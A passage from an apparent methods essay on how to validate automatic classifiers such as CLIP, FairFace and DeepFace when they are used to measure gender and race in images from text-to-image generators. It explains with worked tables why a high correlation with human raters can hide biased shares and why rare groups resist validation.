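|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 20% | 40% | +20 |
| 40% | 50% | +10 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | −10 |
| 100% | 80% | −20 |

The correlation in this table is exactly 1. With a limited number of images it will be lower, since the judge makes more errors than expected on some prompts and fewer on others. For $n$ images per prompt, the variance this adds to the judged share is

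$$\frac{p\times0.8\times0.2+(1-p)\times0.7\times0.3}{n}$$

With 50 images and an average share of 50%, it comes to 0.0037, which is a standard deviation of about six points. If the human-labelled shares have a standard deviation of 0.35 across prompts, the judged shares vary by 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 because of real differences between prompts. The correlation is therefore about

$$r=\frac{0.175}{\sqrt{0.175^2+0.0037}}=0.94$$

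This judge mislabels 20% of women and 30% of men, or about a quarter of all images. The assumed spread is realistic for gender and occupation, where some prompts yield almost no women and others almost no men. (The six shares in the table above have a standard deviation of 0.34.)

The result also depends on two things that have nothing to do with the quality of the judge. Here is the same judge with other sets of prompts and images:

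| Standard deviation of the human-labelled shares | Correlation, 50 images per prompt | Correlation, 250 images per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

A research team could raise the correlation between CLIP and human raters from 0.64 to 0.99 by adding nurses and roofers to the prompts and generating more images of each, without changing CLIP.

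Something similar happened in Zhang and colleagues' study of clothes, which tested CLIP itself. They measured how well plain CLIP similarity separates single images with an item from those without it, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the item scores higher than a random one without it. The table compares the AUC with Kendall's tau, the rank correlation they found between CLIP and people. The real differences between women and men come from prompts that named the item.

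| Generator | AUC on single images | Average real difference between genders | Tau, real differences | Tau, artificial differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.812 | 18 points | 0.714 | 0.526 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.860 | 14 points | 0.567 | 0.665 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.923 | 12 points | 0.309 | 0.709 |

CLIP recognised clothes best in DALL-E 2's images, but its correlation with human raters was lowest for that generator. DALL-E 2 usually followed the prompt for both genders, so many of the differences between them were close to zero and hard to rank. In the artificial cases, where the researchers chose a wide range of differences for every generator, the order of the generators by correlation reversed and matched their order by AUC. Three generators with 15 real differences each are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches what the formula predicts.

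### What CLIP would score on such a test

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how CLIP would do on the test used for FairFace. In the images that Lyu and colleagues counted as usable, plain CLIP recognised 90.15% of women and 97.45% of men. With 50 images per prompt and a standard deviation of 0.35, those rates give a correlation of 0.99 for gender, about the same as FairFace's. But if all the images for a prompt such as "nurse" showed women, CLIP would be expected to label only 90% of them as women, and an audit could wrongly report that one in ten of the nurses is a man.

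Race is a more striking example. Gaintseva and colleagues found that CLIP recognised only 26% of the people in SDXL's images whom GPT-4o labelled as White. They don't report how often CLIP labels other people as White. If we assume 5%, CLIP's expected White share rises from 5% for a prompt that produces no White people to 26% for one that produces only White people, a slope of 0.21. With 50 images per prompt, the correlation would still be about 0.83, not far below FairFace's 0.87. With 250 it would be 0.96, and someone who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that CLIP misses three quarters of White people.

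FairFace and CLIP are similarly accurate on some images. On the cropped faces from explicit prompts in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, both classified race correctly 95–96% of the time and gender more than 99% of the time, while DeepFace was correct 88% of the time on race and 93% on gender. So FairFace's results may also hold for CLIP on cropped faces with clear demographic traits, but the *EquiSteer* results show that they don't hold for race in whole images from neutral prompts.

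### How much the published values support

A very high correlation limits some kinds of error, including random mislabeling. Random errors scatter the shares around the line, and the correlation can be close to 1 only if that scatter is small. The next table gives the highest error rate compatible with a given correlation, assuming 50 images per prompt, a standard deviation of 0.35 and errors equally common for women and men.

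| Correlation | Highest share of mislabelled images |
|---|---|
| 0.995 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 24% |

FairFace's correlation with human raters for gender in DALL-E 2's images is given as 1, which means it was at least 0.995 before rounding. This is good evidence that FairFace labels most individual images correctly. A slightly lower correlation of 0.95 permits nearly five times as many errors.

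Even a 5% error rate matters for the explicit prompts, where Naik and Nushi relied on FairFace alone. Errors at that rate could account for all the women FairFace found in DALL-E 2's images for prompts like "male childcare worker". They are far too few to explain some of the results for Stable Diffusion, where women made up 60% of the images for "a male administrative assistant" and 53% for "a male receptionist".

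A correlation with human raters is easier to interpret next to the correlation a judge could achieve without looking at the images. Naik and Nushi found that the human-labelled shares of women correlated with US labour statistics at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. A judge that ignored the images and looked up each occupation in the statistics would have achieved the same correlations. For gender and occupation, a correlation of 0.85 is therefore no evidence that a judge uses the images. The statistics correlated much less with race, at only 0.18 and 0.20 for the White share and 0.30 and 0.51 for the Black share, so FairFace's correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 must come mostly from the images.

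The comparison matters especially for CLIP, which has learned associations between jobs and gender from captions. Suppose it classifies ambiguous images by the stereotype of the job, and its results are 5%, 50% and 95% women for three jobs where human raters see 20%, 50% and 80%. The correlation is 1, but the audit would make the generator look far more stereotyped than it is. The error shows in the slope of CLIP's percentages against the raters', which is 1.5. If CLIP's error rates were the same for every job, the slope would be sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which can't exceed 1. A slope clearly above 1 therefore suggests that CLIP's errors follow the stereotype.

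For Black people, a few occupations may account for most of the correlation. According to the human labels, DALL-E 2 produced no Black people for 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion produced none for 37%. In a hypothetical set of ten prompts, human raters label 0% of the people as Black for nine prompts and 60% for the tenth. The judge's figures are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 and 6% for the nine and 50% for the tenth. The correlation is 0.98, but it depends entirely on the tenth prompt because the human figure is the same for the other nine.

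In their study of OpenAI's video generator Sora, Sun and colleagues calculated how much closer CLIP places videos of the winners of seven academic awards to videos of White people than to videos of Black people. This measure correlated at 0.99 with the percentage of winners who were not Black. But four of the awards had never had a Black winner, and in two others the share of Black winners was at most about 3%. Only the Nobel Peace Prize, with 12 Black winners out of 111, stood clearly apart, and one outlier among seven points can easily produce a correlation of 0.99.

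That 0.99 also measures CLIP's agreement with records of past winners, not with human raters. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' correlations of 0.93 and 0.83 compare CLIP's measures with the percentages of men and of White people in 17 occupations. When they did check CLIP against people, they tested only whether both found bias in the same direction, for example towards men. CLIP and people agreed on the direction for the occupations and awards with significant bias. This is weaker evidence of agreement than a correlation, because a judge that reports 55% men where people see 95% would pass.

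FairFace's lowest correlations were for White people. One plausible reason is that its error rate depends on who else is in the images. Suppose a judge labels 30% of Latino people as White but only 2% of Black people. An all-Latino occupation would then appear 30% White and an all-Black one 2% White, though both have no White people. Plotted against the human ratings, the judge's percentages would no longer lie on one line, and the correlation would drop. Such a judge would also mislead an audit about which occupation is whiter, whereas a judge with constant error rates would get this right on average.

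### Ranking prompts, measuring levels and trusting single labels

When error rates are roughly constant, a high correlation justifies ranking prompts that are far apart. If the judge from the worked example reports 35% women among chief executives and 75% among nurses, there are almost certainly more women in the images of nurses. The ranking is less reliable when prompts are close together. If people see 40% women for one prompt and 60% for another, with 50 images per prompt, this judge will report 50% and 60% on average, with a chance error of about six points on each. It will therefore put the two in the wrong order about one time in eight.

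A correlation alone is not enough to support claims about the size of a share. If 10% of the engineers in a generator's images are women, the judge in the example would report 35%. An auditor who compared this with a labour statistic of 15% would conclude that the generator shows too many women, when it shows too few.

Changes in a share suffer too, because the judge's slope shrinks them. Suppose a developer raises the share of women among engineers from 20% to 50%. The judge would report an increase from 40% to 55%, half the real improvement. (Knowing the error rates makes it possible to correct for this.)

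A correlation across prompts offers little assurance about single labels. Disagreements can be extreme even when the correlation is calculated from ratings of images rather than from shares. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes in generated images, compares human ratings with those of two models that can interpret images. The correlation was 0.84 for the cases about race, gender, profession and age combined. Yet people gave one image of a person driving a golf cart an average of 4.25, while one of the models gave it 0.00. Another image, of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies, got 0.42 from people and 4.00 from both models.

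In the same benchmark, the correlation with human raters was only 0.51 for one model and 0.60 for the other in the categories that are harder to see in a picture. A single figure for all categories would have hidden these low correlations, just as an average over gender, race and age could hide that a judge can't tell age.

### The DeepFace study of 2024

Yamani and Baslyman (2024) provide a useful contrast, because they give both an accuracy on single images and a correlation. They studied Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of six occupations, with one of six races named in the prompt. For gender, they report an F1 score of 0.94 and a correlation of 0.80. (F1 combines two fractions, the members of a group whom the judge recognises and the people it puts in the group who really belong there. It is 1 for a perfect judge.)

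Those two figures for gender measure a combination of image captioning and DeepFace, the tool the study used for race and age. Yamani and Baslyman first had a captioning model describe each image and took the gender from words such as "woman" or "boy". They used DeepFace only when the caption gave no gender. With DeepFace alone, F1 was 0.81 and the correlation only 0.41.

This judge had an F1 of 0.81 but a correlation of 0.41, while the one in the worked example was wrong on a quarter of images and reached 0.94. The correlation was probably lower because the researchers correlated scores for "inclusion" instead of group shares. They invented 5,000 users with random genders and with ages between 15 and 65. For each combination of race and occupation, they drew five images per user and scored the one that best matched the user's gender and age. An image of the wrong gender scored zero.

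A female user therefore gets nothing from five images of men, but a fairly high score as soon as the judge mistakes one of the men for a woman. If it mislabels 10% of men, this happens in

$$1-0.9^5=41\%$$

of such sets. A share averages over errors, whereas a best-of-five score magnifies them. The two correlations are for this reason not comparable, and a reader who sees 0.80 next to FairFace's 0.99 can't tell from those numbers which judge is better.

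The human labels in this study are also less independent than those of the crowdworkers. The first author reviewed the automatic labels and corrected the wrong ones, and Yamani and Baslyman acknowledge that this pulls the human labels towards the model's. Their correlations are probably too high as a result. (Elsewhere they give 0.88 instead of 0.80 for what appears to be the same comparison.)

Their results for race show that automatic labels can rank occupations almost correctly and still misjudge whether one meets a minimum score. They gave each occupation a diversity score, which is higher when the six races appear more evenly, and compared the scores from DeepFace's labels with those from the human-corrected labels. Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, was 0.94. Only secretaries and software developers, the two least diverse occupations, swapped places.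 But the researchers set 0.70 as the minimum score for a diverse generator. If that minimum were applied to single occupations, bakers would pass with DeepFace's labels (0.712) and fail with the corrected ones (0.635).

### What to report beside the correlation

The simplest addition is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's share and the human-labelled share:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|y_i-x_i|$$

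The mean absolute error is in percentage points, so a reader can compare it directly with the effect the audit claims to have found. For the six shares in the worked example, it is 15 points. Averaging the signed errors instead gives the bias, which is +5 points in this example. A small bias can hide large errors in opposite directions, so it can't replace the mean absolute error. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, reports the mean absolute error of its AI judge because a judge that is always too strict by the same amount can have a high correlation with the human grades and still be far from them.

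Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, offered a single number that penalises both scatter and a wrong level. It measures how closely the points follow the line on which the judge's share equals the human one:

$$\rho_c=\frac{2\,s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $s_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two lists of shares, and $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances. If the judge adds a constant to every share, the last term grows and the coefficient falls. If it compresses the shares, the two variances become unequal and the coefficient also falls. Neither error changes Pearson's correlation.

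Bland and Altman's own proposal was to look at the differences between the two methods. Their limits of agreement are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, a range that should contain about 95% of them. This is how the judge from the worked example compares with a much better one, which mislabels 3% of each gender:

| Measure | Judge wrong on 25% of images | Judge wrong on 3% of images |
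|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference | +5 points | 0 points |
| Limits of agreement | −31 to +41 points | −6 to +6 points |

The limits show most clearly that the first judge is unfit to measure a share. However, *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* explains that they assume the mean and spread of the differences are the same across the whole range. That is false for the first judge, which overstates low shares and understates high ones. Along with the limits, a paper should include a plot of the differences against the average of the two shares, which would show this pattern as a falling line.

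*CliniCIRCA* (2026) found such a gap between ranking and measuring. An AI judge counted the errors in summaries of psychiatric patients' records, and a human annotator checked them. Spearman's correlation was 0.768, but Lin's coefficient was 0.103. On average, the judge counted 4.3 errors too many per summary, with limits of agreement from −25.7 to +34.3. Pearson's correlation was 0.511 and was particularly affected by one summary in which the judge counted 100 errors and the annotator counted 5. The study concludes that the judge can rank the summaries but its counts are not valid error rates.

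All these measures describe shares. To find out where the errors come from, one needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gave each label to the members of each human-labelled group. For the judge in the example, with 44 prompts, 50 images each and equal numbers of women and men, it would look like this:

| | Judge: woman | Judge: man |
|---|---|---|
| **People: woman** | 880 | 220 |
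| **People: man** | 330 | 770 |

Sensitivity is 880/1,100 and specificity is 770/1,100. A reader can use these two fractions to calculate the line and the expected error at any share. For race, the matrix also shows which groups the judge confuses, such as White and Latino people.

Separate matrices are useful for prompts that yield mostly men and prompts that yield mostly women, because a judge's error rates may differ between the two. If it mistakes 2% of male roofers for women but 15% of male housekeepers, a matrix pooled over all occupations would give a single rate that is wrong for both.

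## Why rare groups cannot be validated, and what to do

Nobody can fill in a confusion matrix for a group that the generator never depicts. For this reason, Naik and Nushi could not compute a meaningful correlation for seven of their thirteen categories: people under 18, people over 60, and every race except Black and White. They acknowledge that nobody knows how well FairFace would do on these groups, which are often the ones auditors most want to know about.

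### Undefined and unstable correlations

Suppose human raters find no Southeast Asian person in the images for any of 44 occupations. Every human-labelled share is then 0, and so is the average. In Pearson's formula, every difference from that average is 0, which makes both the numerator and the denominator 0:

$$r=\frac{0}{0}$$

The result is undefined whatever the judge outputs, so a judge that wrongly detects Southeast Asian people in half of the occupations gets the same result as one that correctly detects none.

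If the group appears in just one occupation, the correlation exists but is close to a coin toss. Say that people find one Southeast Asian person in the 2,200 images (50 per occupation). If the judge also finds exactly one, but in the images for a different occupation, the correlation is

$$r=-\frac{1}{N-1}=-\frac{1}{43}\approx-0.02$$

Some other possible outcomes:

| Images the judge labels Southeast Asian | Wrong labels | Correlation |
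|---|---|---|
| The right one | 0 | 1.00 |
| The right one and 19 others from the same occupation | 19 | 1.00 |
| The right one and one from each of three other occupations | 3 | 0.48 |
| One from another occupation instead | 2 | −0.02 |

A judge with 19 wrong labels gets a perfect score, while one with three gets 0.48. Neither score is much evidence of how well a judge recognises Southeast Asian people, since the images contain only one.

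The correlations for Black people have a milder version of this problem. DALL-E 2's correlation of 0.99 depends on about a dozen occupations where the human-labelled share wasn't zero. Stable Diffusion's is slightly lower, at 0.98, but is better evidence because it depends on about 27 such occupations.

### Why high accuracy means little for a rare group

Switching to another measure doesn't solve the problem. In *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to count men and women while studying which prompt words cause an imbalance. They checked CLIP against DeepFace on 140 people cropped from Stable Diffusion's images of a respected doctor at a hospital. DeepFace labelled only 13 of them women.

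CLIP agreed with DeepFace on 84% of the crops. Its precision for women, the fraction of its "woman" labels that DeepFace shared, was only 0.36. The published figures are enough to reconstruct the whole table:

| | CLIP: woman | CLIP: man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepFace: woman** | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| **DeepFace: man** | 21 | 106 | 127 |
| **Total** | 33 | 107 | 140 |

CLIP classifies 24% of the doctors as women, while DeepFace classifies 9% as women. A judge that always answered "man" would have agreed with DeepFace on 91% of the crops. CLIP agreed with DeepFace less often than that, and kappa is about 0.45. Lin and colleagues conclude that CLIP is consistent with other classifiers and largely unbiased, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

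CLIP may not have been wrong all 21 times, because DeepFace is also an automatic judge and has a record of mistakes on gender. If people looked at the 21 crops and saw women in 15 of them, CLIP's precision would be 27/33, or 82%. CLIP and DeepFace disagree on only 22 crops, so three raters could decide which is right on each one in about half an hour.

Some of the low precision comes from the shortage of women. Lin and colleagues also tested CLIP on 162,770 photographs of celebrities, 58% of them women. Its precision for women there was 0.97, and it mislabelled about 4% of the men as women. At the same error rate, it would mislabel about five of the 127 male doctors as women. With 12 women correctly labelled, its precision would then be about 0.7.

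The effect grows as the group gets rarer. Here is a hypothetical judge that recognises 90% of a group's members and wrongly includes 3% of everyone else:

| True share | Share according to the judge | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5% | 93.5% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 96.3% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 2% | 4.7% | 96.9% | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 96.9% | 0.23 | 0.36 |

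The error rates are the same in every row. Accuracy goes up because almost everyone is now outside the group, but most of the people the judge puts in the group don't belong there. Sensitivity (90% here) is a better measure for a rare group because it doesn't depend on how common the group is, but measuring it requires members of the group.

### How little ten cases show

Suppose an audit's test set contains ten people from a rare group and the judge recognises nine of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could be almost anywhere from 55% to 100%.

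The textbook method for such an interval, called the Wald interval, takes the measured fraction plus and minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well enough with hundreds of cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 264 of 300 cases. The Wald interval is then about 84.3% to 91.7%, and Wilson's interval, which is more reliable for small samples and extreme fractions, is 83.8% to 91.2%. With ten cases the choice of method matters much more:

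| Recognised | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 71–109% | 60–98% | 55–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% | 69–100% |
| 45 of 50 | 82–98% | 79–96% | 78–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 84–96% | 83–94% | 82–95% |

The Wald interval extends to a sensitivity of 109% in the first row and has zero width in the second, implying no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper about small test sets for language models, warns against such intervals and recommends Wilson's or a Bayesian one. The Clopper-Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true value in at least 95% of samples, so it is often wider than necessary. For the 12 of 13 women in Lin and colleagues' comparison, it runs from 64% to nearly 100%.

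Even these intervals may be too narrow, because their calculation counts every face as separate evidence. If a generator draws ten Middle Eastern men with much the same face, those images amount to only one or two separate cases, because a judge that gets that face right will get all ten right.

The same arithmetic applies to a group that doesn't appear at all. For the prompt "person", Naik and Nushi found no East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern people among DALL-E 2's 50 images. If DALL-E 2 gave 6% of its people one of these labels, the chance of seeing none in 50 images would be

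$$0.94^{50}=4.5\%$$

So a true share of nearly 6% is compatible with the result. As a rule of thumb, finding none in $n$ images rules out shares above about $3/n$. Fifty images can show only that a group is uncommon, not that the generator never depicts it.

More raters don't help either. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 30 people sorted 100 Stable Diffusion images of financial managers by race and gender. By majority vote, they labeled 85 of the images as White men and only one as a non-White woman. A judge tested on that one image would score either 0% or 100%, and even if it labeled the image correctly, its true sensitivity could be as low as 2.5%.

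### Random checks miss rare groups

Audits often validate a judge by having someone check a random sample of its labels, which is a sensible way to test a large overall finding. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people in the audited images as men. One researcher checked 50 of the 8,100 images and agreed with 48 of the labels. If the true split were even, DeepFace would have had to mislabel more than half of the women to produce 76.4%, and the researcher would have seen about 13 errors instead of two. Even this small sample therefore rules out an even split.

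A sample of 50 images is too small to check the results for individual occupations. The audit covers 80 combinations of occupation and open-source generator, so the sample can't include one image of each. If DeepFace classifies 2% of one generator's mechanics as women, the check provides no direct evidence on whether those classifications are correct.

Mucher and colleagues checked more images, but their rarest group was also much rarer. Their random sample of 300 would include only about one of the 172 people from Imagen 4 Fast whom Gemini labelled Black. Those 172 had much lighter skin on average than the people labelled Black in Stable Diffusion's images (50.1 against 31.5 on a lightness scale from 0 to 100). If Gemini had mislabelled some darker-skinned Hispanic or White people as Black, that would have raised the Imagen group's average lightness, and the random check could hardly have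 detected the error.

One person could check all 172 Imagen images that Gemini labelled as showing a Black person in about an hour and a half, at half a minute each. This would find the people Gemini had wrongly labelled Black, but not the Black people it had labelled something else, who could be anywhere in Imagen's other 14,828 images.

### Generating more images

The obvious remedy is to keep generating images until enough members of the group appear. A hundred is a reasonable target, since it would estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about six points either way. If the group makes up 1% of the images, finding 100 members takes about 10,000 images. Rating each image three times, at half a minute per rating and $12 an hour, would cost about $3,000 for a single prompt.

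*Capturing variability in children's faces* describes a search of this kind. To get pictures of children of five perceived races, the researchers generated 50,000 random faces with StyleGAN2, an image generator that takes no written prompt. One researcher then picked out faces that looked between 3 and 12 years old until there were 80 to 100 for each race. This yielded about 500 usable faces, or one for every 100 generated.

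Someone hand-picking South Asian children from thousands of pictures will tend to take the obvious ones and pass over a child who might be South Asian or Latino. A judge tested on that selection would look better than it is. Labelling every image in a random sample avoids this problem, but that labelling is why the search takes so much work.

Some groups are too rare even for this approach. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 10,000 images for each of 32 professions with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Their own classifier, which put East and Southeast Asians in one category, labelled 0.0% of people as Asian in seven professions, including firefighters, janitors and journalists. It labelled 0.01% of accountants as Asian, which is one image out of 10,000. At that rate, collecting 100 images of Asian accountants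 would require generating a million images.

Pooling the professions yields plenty of Asian people, but most come from one profession. The classifier labelled 91.7% of the sushi chefs as Asian. The published percentages add up to about 14,000 Asian people in all 320,000 images, and roughly two thirds of them were sushi chefs. A judge could do well on such a test set by recognising the headband and the knife. This would be a particular worry with CLIP because it compares the whole picture with the description.

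### Asking for the group in the prompt

Naming the group in the prompt requires far fewer images. A prompt like "an East Asian accountant" should yield an East Asian person nearly every time, so 100 images might provide nearly 100 cases. People can then label the images as usual.

Some studies skip the human labels and treat the prompt itself as the correct answer. The most recent example is the test in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, from October 2026. It used two generators, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and worked as follows:

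1. Ask for groups of two, three or four people who all share one race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". The races are White, Black, Asian and Indian.
2. Run a face detector and keep only the images with exactly the requested number of faces.
3. Crop the faces, which gives 1,832 crops, and give each the race and gender named in the prompt.
4. Compare these labels with the output of CLIP, FairFace and DeepFace.

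CLIP matched the prompt on 95.3% of the crops for race and 99.9% for gender, about as often as FairFace did.

The method largely solves the problem of numbers. If the crops were spread evenly, each race would have about 458 of them, including races that the same generators might seldom depict unasked. (The crops come from somewhere between 458 and 916 images, and people in the same image probably resemble one another, so the results are less precise than 1,832 separate portraits would make them.)

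This approach relies on several assumptions, the most obvious being that the generator followed the prompt. If it produced a White woman when the prompt specified an Indian one, a judge that correctly answered "White" would be marked wrong. CLIP's 95.3% on race could therefore reflect a perfect judge and a generator that departed from the prompt in nearly 5% of cases. For gender, the 99.9% match means that the generator almost always followed the prompt, unless it and CLIP made the same mistakes.

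Shared mistakes could also inflate the score, since both generators use CLIP's text encoder. If the encoder associates "Indian" with certain clothes or jewellery, the generator may draw these and the CLIP judge may then recognise them, whether or not a person would have called the face Indian. The study's three judges agreed closely with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 for race), which makes it less likely that CLIP alone was responding to such cues, but the study did not ask people what they saw in the images.

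The test also leaves out Middle Eastern and Latino people, because earlier work had found that judges often confuse them with other groups. That is a fair reason not to use those categories in an audit, but the 95% then applies only to four of the races that are easier to judge, and some of the groups that Naik and Nushi did not test remain untested.

AlDahoul and colleagues did include both groups, and their results show what can go wrong. They built a version of SDXL meant to depict six races equally. It has twelve sets of weights, one for each combination of race and gender, and uses one of them at random for each image. Each race should therefore make up a sixth of the images. This is what their classifier found for doctors:

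| Race | Intended share | Share according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| White | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Black | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Asian | 16.7% | 15.1% |
| Indian | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Middle Eastern | 16.7% | 27.7% |
| Latino | 16.7% | 5.7% |

Four races are close to their targets. Latino and Middle Eastern doctors together make up 33.3%, exactly the intended total, but the classifier found far too few Latino doctors and far too many Middle Eastern ones. It apparently labelled about two thirds of the doctors meant to be Latino as Middle Eastern. Either the classifier misread them or the generator drew people who look Middle Eastern, and AlDahoul and colleagues suspect that SDXL's training data mixes up the two groups. Human labels on a hundred of the images would show which explanation is right, which can't be determined from these figures alone.

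### Are requested faces easier to judge?

Even with human labels, explicit prompts may produce faces that are unusually easy to classify. A prompt for a Middle Eastern person may produce a face with all the visual conventions the generator has learned for that group. In an audit of neutral prompts, CLIP has to recognise the occasional Middle Eastern doctor in images whose prompts don't mention race.

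AlDahoul and colleagues found that SDXL depicted nearly all requested Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. They also measured how similar the images of each race were to one another, using the cosine similarity between embeddings. Images of Middle Eastern people were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, and images of White people were the least alike. After they trained SDXL further on varied photographs, the average for Middle Eastern people fell to 0.41.

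Their classifier was also more accurate on the requested faces than on photographs. It identified race correctly for 78% of the people in FairFace's photographs and 88% of those in SDXL's images, and gender for 94% and 100%. They take this to mean that the classifier is particularly well suited to SDXL's images. But the requested faces may have been easier to classify because they were stereotypical and shown from the front in sharp focus, which the prompt also specified.

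A prompt can also suggest a group without naming it. Mucher and colleagues used surnames, such as "a person with the last name Kim". All three of their generators came close to the census figures for Chen, Kim and Schmidt, so surnames could be a good source of East Asian test cases. They would work less well for Black people, because Imagen 4 Fast fell short of the census figure for Black people on every prompt where that figure was above 5%. Imagen's faces for Nguyen, Kim and Tran were also unusually similar to one another, so surnames don't guarantee variety.

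The best check is to also test the judge on any faces from the group that appear when the prompt doesn't request them. Twenty such faces would be far too few to measure the judge's sensitivity precisely, but they could show that a result from requested faces doesn't carry over. If the judge recognises 95% of the requested faces but only 10 of the 20 unrequested ones, the confidence interval for the unrequested faces is 27% to 73%. That is well below 95%, which would be reason enough not to use the 95% figure in the audit.

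### Using labelled photographs

Datasets of real faces contain thousands of people from groups that generators seldom depict. They can reveal a judge's weak spots before anyone generates an image. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, tested their classifier on three sets of photographs from outside their own dataset:

| Race | Correctly labelled by FairFace | Correlation reported by Naik and Nushi? |
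|---|---|---|
| White | 90–95% | Yes |
| Black | 70–89% | Yes |
| East Asian | 70–89% | No |
| Middle Eastern | 70–78% | No |
| Indian | 49–69% | No |
| Latino | 17–31% | No |
| Southeast Asian | 15–51% | No |

The groups without a correlation are mostly the ones on which FairFace does worst, so we should not assume that the high correlations for Black and White people extend to everyone else.

This affects some of Naik and Nushi's findings on explicit prompts. For "a Middle Eastern special ed teacher", they report that 17% of Stable Diffusion's images showed White people and 21% showed Indian people. FairFace failed to recognise 22–30% of Middle Eastern people in the photographs. If its error rate was about the same on the generated teachers, its errors could explain more than half of the 38% of images that Naik and Nushi count as the generator's mistakes.

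Results on photographs also suggest that children need a separate test. FairFace classified gender correctly for 82–86% of children under 10, compared with 97–98% of people aged 30–49. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) similarly found that the gender performance of CLIP versions with extra training varied much more with age than with race, with the most noticeable differences at ages 0–2 and 3–9. This problem will rarely arise in an occupation audit, since few job prompts produce children, but it would often arise in an audit with prompts such as "a pupil" or "an orphan".

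On photographs, CLIP classifies gender more accurately than race. Radford and colleagues report that it classified gender with over 95% accuracy for every race in the FairFace dataset, including those that generators rarely depict. When choosing among seven races, AlDahoul and colleagues found that CLIP with written descriptions was 64% accurate, compared with 72% for the FairFace classifier, which had the advantage of being trained on the same dataset.

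None of these figures can replace a test on generated images. When AlDahoul and colleagues tested their classifier on SDXL's faces instead of photographs, it improved on every race except Latino, where it got significantly worse. Results on photographs can therefore underestimate performance for one group and overestimate it for another.

### Balanced test sets

A test set with equal numbers from each group, like the one Luo and colleagues used, measures sensitivity with about the same precision for every group. With 250 people per group, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. In practice, most of the faces from rare groups have to come from prompts that name the group, so the doubts about requested faces apply here too.

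The overall accuracy on a balanced set is easy to misread. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of White people and 60% of people from each of three other races. Its overall accuracy is 69% on a balanced set and 91.5% on images from a generator whose people are 90% White. Readers need separate figures for each race to see that the judge misses two in five members of the smaller groups.

Combining small groups creates the same difficulty. On the outside photographs, FairFace labelled 55–69% of all non-White people correctly. That average combines East Asian people, whom it usually labelled correctly, with Latino people, whom it usually mislabelled.

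### Screening and reweighting

When a group is rare, raters who label images at random spend most of their effort on people outside it. CLIP's scores can help find likely members, even if its final labels are unreliable. But if raters label only high-scoring images, they miss the members with low scores, and CLIP looks more sensitive than it is. So they also need to label some low-scoring images and give those more weight in the estimate.

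Here is how it could work for a group that makes up about 1% of 10,000 images:

1. Set a very loose threshold, so that the judge flags an image whenever the group's description scores anywhere near the top. Say this flags 600 images.
2. Have people label all 600. They find 90 members of the group.
3. Draw a random tenth of the other 9,400 images and have people label those 940. They find one more member.
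4. Count that one as ten, because each labelled image in this part stands for ten.

The estimated size of the group is 90 + 10 = 100. In general, if $\pi_i$ is the probability of image $i$ being selected for labelling, the estimate adds up the weights of all the members found:

$$\text{estimated number in the group}=\sum_{i\ \text{in group}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose the judge's normal rule recognised 75 of these people. Its estimated sensitivity would be 75/100 = 75%, whereas counting only the flagged images would give 75/90 = 83%. People label 1,540 images instead of 10,000, which cuts the cost from about $3,000 to about $460.

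The estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on the one person found in step 3. It would have been 83% if the random tenth had contained no members, and 68% if it had contained two. A looser threshold reduces this uncertainty by leaving fewer members among the unflagged images. Flagging an image when any one of several judges labels it a possible member does the same, especially if the judges fail on different faces.

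In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) developed a more flexible version for tasks in which a class may have only one member per million items. Their method starts with a model's estimate of each item's likely label and chooses which items people should label next. It updates those choices as the labels come in, to make the final estimate as precise as possible for a fixed budget. In their experiments, it had a lower average error than existing methods. They didn't test it on generated faces, but the problem has the same form.

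Screening finds people from a group whom the generator drew without being asked to, so it tests the judge on the images the audit is about. But if the generator drew only three Southeast Asian people in 10,000 images, screening can find at most three.

### Reporting a group as not tested

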